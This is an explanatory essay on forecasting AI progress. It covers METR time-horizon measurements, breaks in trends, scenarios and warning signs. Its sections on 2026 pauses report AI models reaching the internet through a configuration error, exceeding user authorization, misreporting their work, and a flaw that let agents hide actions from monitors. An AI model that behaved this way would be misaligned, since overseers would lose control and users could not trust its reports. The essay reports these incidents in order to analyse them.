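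Closing a 69-fold gap takes 6.1 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, someone who needs 99% reliability would wait about two years longer than someone satisfied with 50%. The real delay could well be longer, because METR measured shorter 80% horizons than this model implies.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Even its 80% figures depend partly on how models perform on long tasks. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at long tasks can appear to get worse at short ones, because the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% point moves down. The same thing may have happened in the calculation from OpenAI's figures, where the slope, β, fell from 1.0 to about 0.66.

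### Too few long tasks

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its horizon depends largely on a few results on the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR said only that Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and described any measurement above that as unreliable.

The shortage of tasks was already a problem for shorter horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of the 14 were exercises in cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which AI companies train their models for commercial reasons. Horizons could therefore grow faster on METR's tasks than on work the companies pay less attention to.

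The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Errors in the human times leave the doubling time unchanged only if they affect all tasks equally. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the long tasks more.

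A precise doubling time can make forecast dates seem more certain than they are. *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)* extends METR's trend to tasks that take a person a working week, month or year, and gives a range of dates for each. It warns that these ranges reflect only the choice of models, not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

### Tests that change

A measured trend can also change because the test changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger set of 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

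Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both task sets. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), almost exactly the ratio of 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and nobody can say which set is closer to real work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests also reporting the whole curve of success against task length, because the 50% point alone leaves out much of the information in the data.

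The software around a model can matter even more than the tasks. In results released on the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The best score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.5%, so progress was very fast on either figure. But a forecaster who compared an early standard score with Astra's 99.9% would attribute the gain from the software change to six months of improvement in the model.

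Forecasters also rarely have long to follow a single test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Epoch's index reduces this problem by linking many tests together, but those links are also estimates. Independent checks are scarce. In Costa's sample of 71 measurements of AI progress, 52 came from METR's January task set, so any bias in that set would affect most of the measurements.

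### Exponential, faster or slower?

People who agree on the data still disagree about which curve to extend. METR's trend assumes a constant doubling time. In one version of the forecast behind "AI 2027", each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, infinitely many doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

so a curve that starts with a four-month doubling reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months. Nobody means this literally. It would mean that AI could do tasks of any length that people can do.

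There are two main arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. A person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a one-year project without many new skills, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. AI may also speed up AI research, as METR concluded it had at Anthropic. The measured doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four, which is consistent with faster-than-exponential growth but equally consistent with a single speed-up around 2024.

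The case for slower growth starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its successes. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from this method. It works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as total spending on computing.

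The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Later doublings | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter than the last | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| All four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Each 10% longer than the last | July 2027 | June 2029 |

The dates for a month-long task all fall within about four months of each other, while those for a year-long task span 19 months. Even the latest date for a month-long task is about a year before the start of the mid-2028 to mid-2031 range that Kwa and colleagues got by extending their original trend. If growth instead levels off at a horizon of, say, 1,000 hours, the horizon never reaches a working year.

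Current measurements are too imprecise to show which of these curves is right. After three doublings, the fastest and slowest rows are less than two and a half months apart, while the first interval for Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 16, or four doublings. Mowshowitz similarly warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. METR found no sign of an obstacle that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

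## How should a forecast of transformative change allow for breaks?

A forecast of transformative change should give separate probabilities for the trend continuing, slowing down and jumping ahead, because each implies a different date. Historical shocks help mainly in estimating the chance that progress will slow down or speed up, because they show that outside events can change a technology's funding, the laws that apply to it and how urgently governments want it. They don't show that the technology itself will jump.

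Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference. The Second World War made the US government willing to spend about $2 billion on building a bomb, and without the war the first one would probably have come years later. But physics, not the war, determined how much more powerful the bomb was than earlier explosives. Someone who predicted the war in 1935 would still have had little reason to expect such a large jump in explosive power.

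The dot-com crash and the attacks of 11 September also affected technology through money and policy. The crash cut investment in telecom networks while traffic kept growing, and the attacks increased military demand for drones but had no visible effect on computing. These events are therefore reasonable evidence that a shock could delay AI or speed it up, but poor evidence that AI will make a sudden leap.

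### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

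OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026).

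A second pause followed in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, as well as tests and other work in which they used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found.

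OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), in tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so users waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

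OpenAI may not have solved the problems behind the delay before the release. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. The same few months therefore contain evidence for both a slowdown and a speed-up.

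So far the interruptions have been too short to affect a forecast that looks several years ahead. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, they would have held back by about one point Epoch's index, which rises by around 15 points a year. OpenAI wrote that the August pause did not halt all research. Its competitors also kept releasing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that by 10 November Google had released Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

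Permanent safety measures could delay a company more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In the worst case, a company would have to monitor everything it does, which would take a sixth of its computing power. If its total computing power doubles every year, this would set the company back about three months (log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 years). The delay would not grow, because the computing power left for other work would still double every year.

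Longer delays have become more plausible since then. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model at least six weeks, to January, and longer if its safeguards were not ready. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said no safety incident had caused the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. He also called for a federal law that would require risk assessments before each new training run and let a regulator block dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Unlike a voluntary pause at one company, a binding limit on all companies could slow the whole field for years.

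Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company has paused. Some readers of OpenAI's August announcement suspected that safety could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A forecaster should treat a safety pause as evidence about policy and a failed run as evidence about the technology.

### A forecast with two kinds of break

Suppose a trend will reach some threshold at the end of year 8 if nothing interrupts it. Each year brings a 5% chance of a slowdown that halves the pace from then on and a 2% chance of a jump that reaches the threshold at once, but the trend can break only once.

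The chance of a year without a break is 93%, so the chance of eight such years is 0.93⁸, or 56%. In the other 44% of cases a break comes first, and two-sevenths of those breaks are jumps. The chance of arrival by year 8 is therefore

0.93⁸ + (2/7) × (1 − 0.93⁸) ≈ 0.56 + 0.13 ≈ 69%

The remaining 31% are slowdowns. If a slowdown begins at the start of year k, the remaining 9 − k years of progress take twice as long, so the trend reaches the threshold in year 17 − k. A slowdown in year 1 delays arrival to year 16, and one in year 8 delays it only to year 9.

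The breaks leave the median date at year 8 but move the average to about year 9. A forecaster who gives only the median would report the same date as an extrapolation that ignores breaks, even though there is almost a one-in-three chance of a later arrival.

The next table changes one rate at a time from the values in the first row.

| Yearly chance of a slowdown | Yearly chance of a jump | Arrival by year 4 | By year 8 | By year 12 |
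|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 69% | 82% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% | 47% | 67% |
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 71% | 83% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 66% | 81% |

Doubling the chance of a slowdown lowers the chance of arrival by year 8 from 69% to 47%. Doubling the chance of a jump raises the chance of arrival by year 8 by only two percentage points, because most of the cases that jump would have arrived by then anyway, but it doubles the chance of arrival by year 4. Forecasters should therefore put the most effort into estimating the chance of a slowdown if they want to know whether the technology will arrive roughly on schedule, and the chance of a jump if they worry about having too little time.

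The 0.1% in the last row is AI Impacts' higher estimate for jumps worth at least a century of progress. It is probably too low here, because a jump worth eight years would always be enough, and smaller jumps are more common.

The length of a slowdown matters as much as its frequency. If the pace recovered after two years, every slowdown would delay arrival by exactly one year, and all the late cases would arrive in year 9. The pauses of 2026 should therefore not count as slowdowns in a model like this one. A forecaster who counted every pause would get a yearly rate far above 5%, but would be wrong to assume that each one halves the pace for good.

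The example also assumes that the threshold is correct and that the technology always arrives eventually. A realistic forecast needs a separate probability that it never arrives, as Sandberg's model of brain emulation showed.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps in AI

The chance of a jump is the hardest number to choose for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI could go very abruptly from modest economic importance to overwhelming power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects a fast but mostly continuous transition. They argued about it at length in online conversations that the institute published in 2021.

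Christiano had made his view testable in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four would take 19% annual growth, so even Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be far faster than world output has ever grown.

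His main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That earlier system would already be very valuable, so companies would have invested heavily in it and made most of the easy improvements. AI Impacts gives a similar explanation for why the measures people care about most tend to move smoothly.

Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and humans became able to travel to the Moon, while chimpanzees cannot get even a small fraction of the way. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so those abilities appeared as a side effect. He expects AI companies to find the intermediate stages because they are deliberately trying to make their systems useful.

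Yudkowsky also compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out while each neutron produced, on average, slightly fewer than one replacement. A tiny, smooth change in the reactor raised that figure to 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled every two minutes. He thinks AI systems that improve themselves could have a similar threshold, and that forecasters could not locate it from steady progress on a measure beforehand.

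AI Impacts' page on the likelihood of discontinuous progress covers these arguments and several others, including the argument that AI may lack a single component, like a car missing its last wheel, and become enormously more useful when somebody adds it. This sometimes happens, as when aircraft gained the range to cross the Atlantic. But people usually find uses for incomplete versions of a technology, as they have with AI, which leaves less room for a sudden gain.

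Another argument is that AI could improve smoothly and still have sudden effects if it becomes slightly cheaper than people at many jobs at once. Businesses' slow adoption of AI in 2026 is some evidence against this, although companies might move faster if a system could replace a worker completely. AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments justified a probability much above the very low base rate for all technologies. It acknowledged that many people who had thought about the subject disagreed, and it considered the question open.

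In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they had fairly similar expectations for the near future. They found one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 16/8, or two. If they had not reached it by the end of 2025, the evidence would have favored Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or only about 1.1, assuming that Yudkowsky meant exactly 16%.

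A factor of two is modest evidence about a much larger disagreement. Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but the result still fits his general picture quite well, because it followed weaker systems from Google DeepMind that had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier.

Later results partly support each of them. Scores on individual tests such as ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath have risen extremely fast, while Epoch's combined index has climbed steadily. This suggests that forecasts of a particular ability should assign a higher probability to a jump than forecasts of AI in general. Neither pattern shows what would happen if AI took over its own development. World output is not growing at anything like 19% a year, but Yudkowsky had expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, so the lack of such growth doesn't count against him.

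### Wider intervals and base rates

The simplest way to allow for breaks is to widen the prediction interval. In the invented forecast, an interval from year 6 to year 14 contains the arrival date about 82% of the time. It extends two years before the median and six years after it, so adding the same number of years on each side would give the wrong shape. For a long data series, the error formula from Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model already gives a reasonable width.

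People who choose an interval by intuition usually make it too narrow. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, Harvard business students gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the right answer to factual questions. About 43% of the answers fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2%. But an interval can also be too wide to be useful, and an interval alone doesn't explain what would make the early dates come true.

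Base rates give the numbers some support. AI has had two winters in the seventy years since researchers named the field in 1956, which suggests about a 3% chance a year that one begins. But two cases are very few, and nobody has established that either winter halved the pace of progress. Another winter might also be less likely now that AI companies earn large revenues than it was when the field depended on a few government agencies.

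*Reducing Forecasting Ignorance and Bias*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's 2010 report on disruptive technologies, defines "risk" as cases where the probabilities are thought to be known, "uncertainty" as cases where only the possible outcomes are known, and "ignorance" as cases where even the outcomes are unknown. The invented forecast treats breaks as risk. A real forecaster can list a funding collapse or a ban but has only rough probabilities for them, and some future breaks will not be on anybody's list. It is therefore sensible to leave a few percent of the probability for causes that nobody has named.

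### Scenarios

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, and planners normally write several. The Council thought it difficult or impossible to forecast exactly when an external shock will happen, but that decision makers could learn from simulating its effects and set aside resources beforehand. It also recommended including people of different ages, countries and specialties, and warned against pushing them towards a consensus.

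The most famous success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and other planners there wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about their response, and the company is said to have adapted faster than its competitors. But the story comes largely from Shell's own planners, and companies whose scenarios were useless have had less reason to publicize them.

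In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment in which management students who went through a scenario exercise made better decisions and were less influenced by the wording of the problem. This is evidence that scenarios help people think about a decision, but not that they produce accurate forecasts. Mullins found a lower success rate for scenarios and gaming than for trend analysis, though from very few documents.

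The main danger of scenarios is that they make events seem too likely. Philip Tetlock tested this with experts on Canada and Japan (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). After the experts had worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for a complete set of non-overlapping outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers who were otherwise his best forecasters, apparently because they could easily imagine how each story could come true.

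Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a related error at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group of professionals for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second event cannot be more likely, because it includes the first and adds a condition, but the invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations.

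The most direct correction is to make the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives four scenarios, which together cover every possibility, probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. These total 130%, and dividing each by 1.3 reduces them to 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. This removes the excess but does not correct a probability that was too high relative to the others. A forecaster should therefore set the probabilities from base rates first and write the stories afterwards, mainly to work out the consequences.

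### Warning signs agreed in advance

A warning sign is an observation that people agree beforehand will change the forecast or trigger a response. Agreeing early makes the observation harder to explain away. OpenAI's "Critical" level worked this way, since the company restricted its own work once Astra might have reached that level.

Even a good warning sign produces many false alarms when breaks are rare. Suppose a slowdown has a 5% chance of starting in a given year, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the years when one does and 10% of the years when none does. The probability that a slowdown has started, given the sign, is

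(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

That is six times the original 5%, but more than two-thirds of the alarms are still false. If a second, independent sign of the same quality appears, the probability rises to 77%. A sensible plan could begin with cheap measures after one sign and reserve expensive ones for two. Signs that share a cause, such as two tests from the same laboratory, raise the probability less.

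A new proposal for AI shows how hard it is to choose the right indicator. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is e^L, where L is the average of −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word or fragment a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

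Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture. A forecaster who used perplexity as the only warning sign would have missed that progress. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Differences in how models divide up text also make it hard to compare perplexity across companies. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, the same objection he made to Christiano in 2021. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, and publishing it gives outsiders one more trend to check.

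A warning is also useless if people respond too slowly. In August, OpenAI expected its staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when a model reached the internet in September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the staff did not follow it. The monitoring system could also have missed an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the system.

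### Plans that work in several futures

Some plans can do reasonably well whether the technology arrives early or late. Hardened cockpit doors, for example, would have been useful against almost any hijacking in any year. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND turned this idea into a method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They use a computer to test each plan in many possible futures and look for a plan that never does very badly.

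To illustrate with the invented forecast, suppose a government wants to prepare for the technology. The table gives the total cost of preparations and damage in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Arrives before year 8 (11%) | In year 8 (57%) | Later (31%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be ready by year 8 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 25 | 30 | 26 |
| Start small and expand after a warning | 35 | 15 | 12 | 16 |

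Starting small is the best plan only if the technology arrives late, but it is never more than 15 units worse than the best plan. Being ready by year 8 is the best plan if the trend holds, but it is 80 units worse than the best plan if there is an early jump.

If the chance of a late arrival stays at 31%, the flexible plan has a lower average cost than being ready by year 8 only when the chance of an early arrival is above about 3.5%. At a jump rate of 0.1% a year, that chance is below 1%, so being ready by year 8 has the lower average cost. A government might still reasonably accept the flexible plan's higher average cost if it could not recover from the worst outcome. The flexible plan also depends on a warning that comes in time. Without one, its cost after an early jump could be close to 100 too.

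In *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* (2010), the National Research Council judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard is a good reason to report the chance of an early arrival even when it doesn't move the median date. But it is a poor replacement for checking accuracy, because a forecaster who is always wrong can still claim to have started a useful discussion. The Council also acknowledges that nobody can tell whether a decision was good until later.

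Robust plans are especially hard to evaluate. RAND's method for making them has helped water managers in the western United States plan for droughts that may or may not happen over the next fifty years. These plans are too recent to show whether they do better than plans based on a single forecast.
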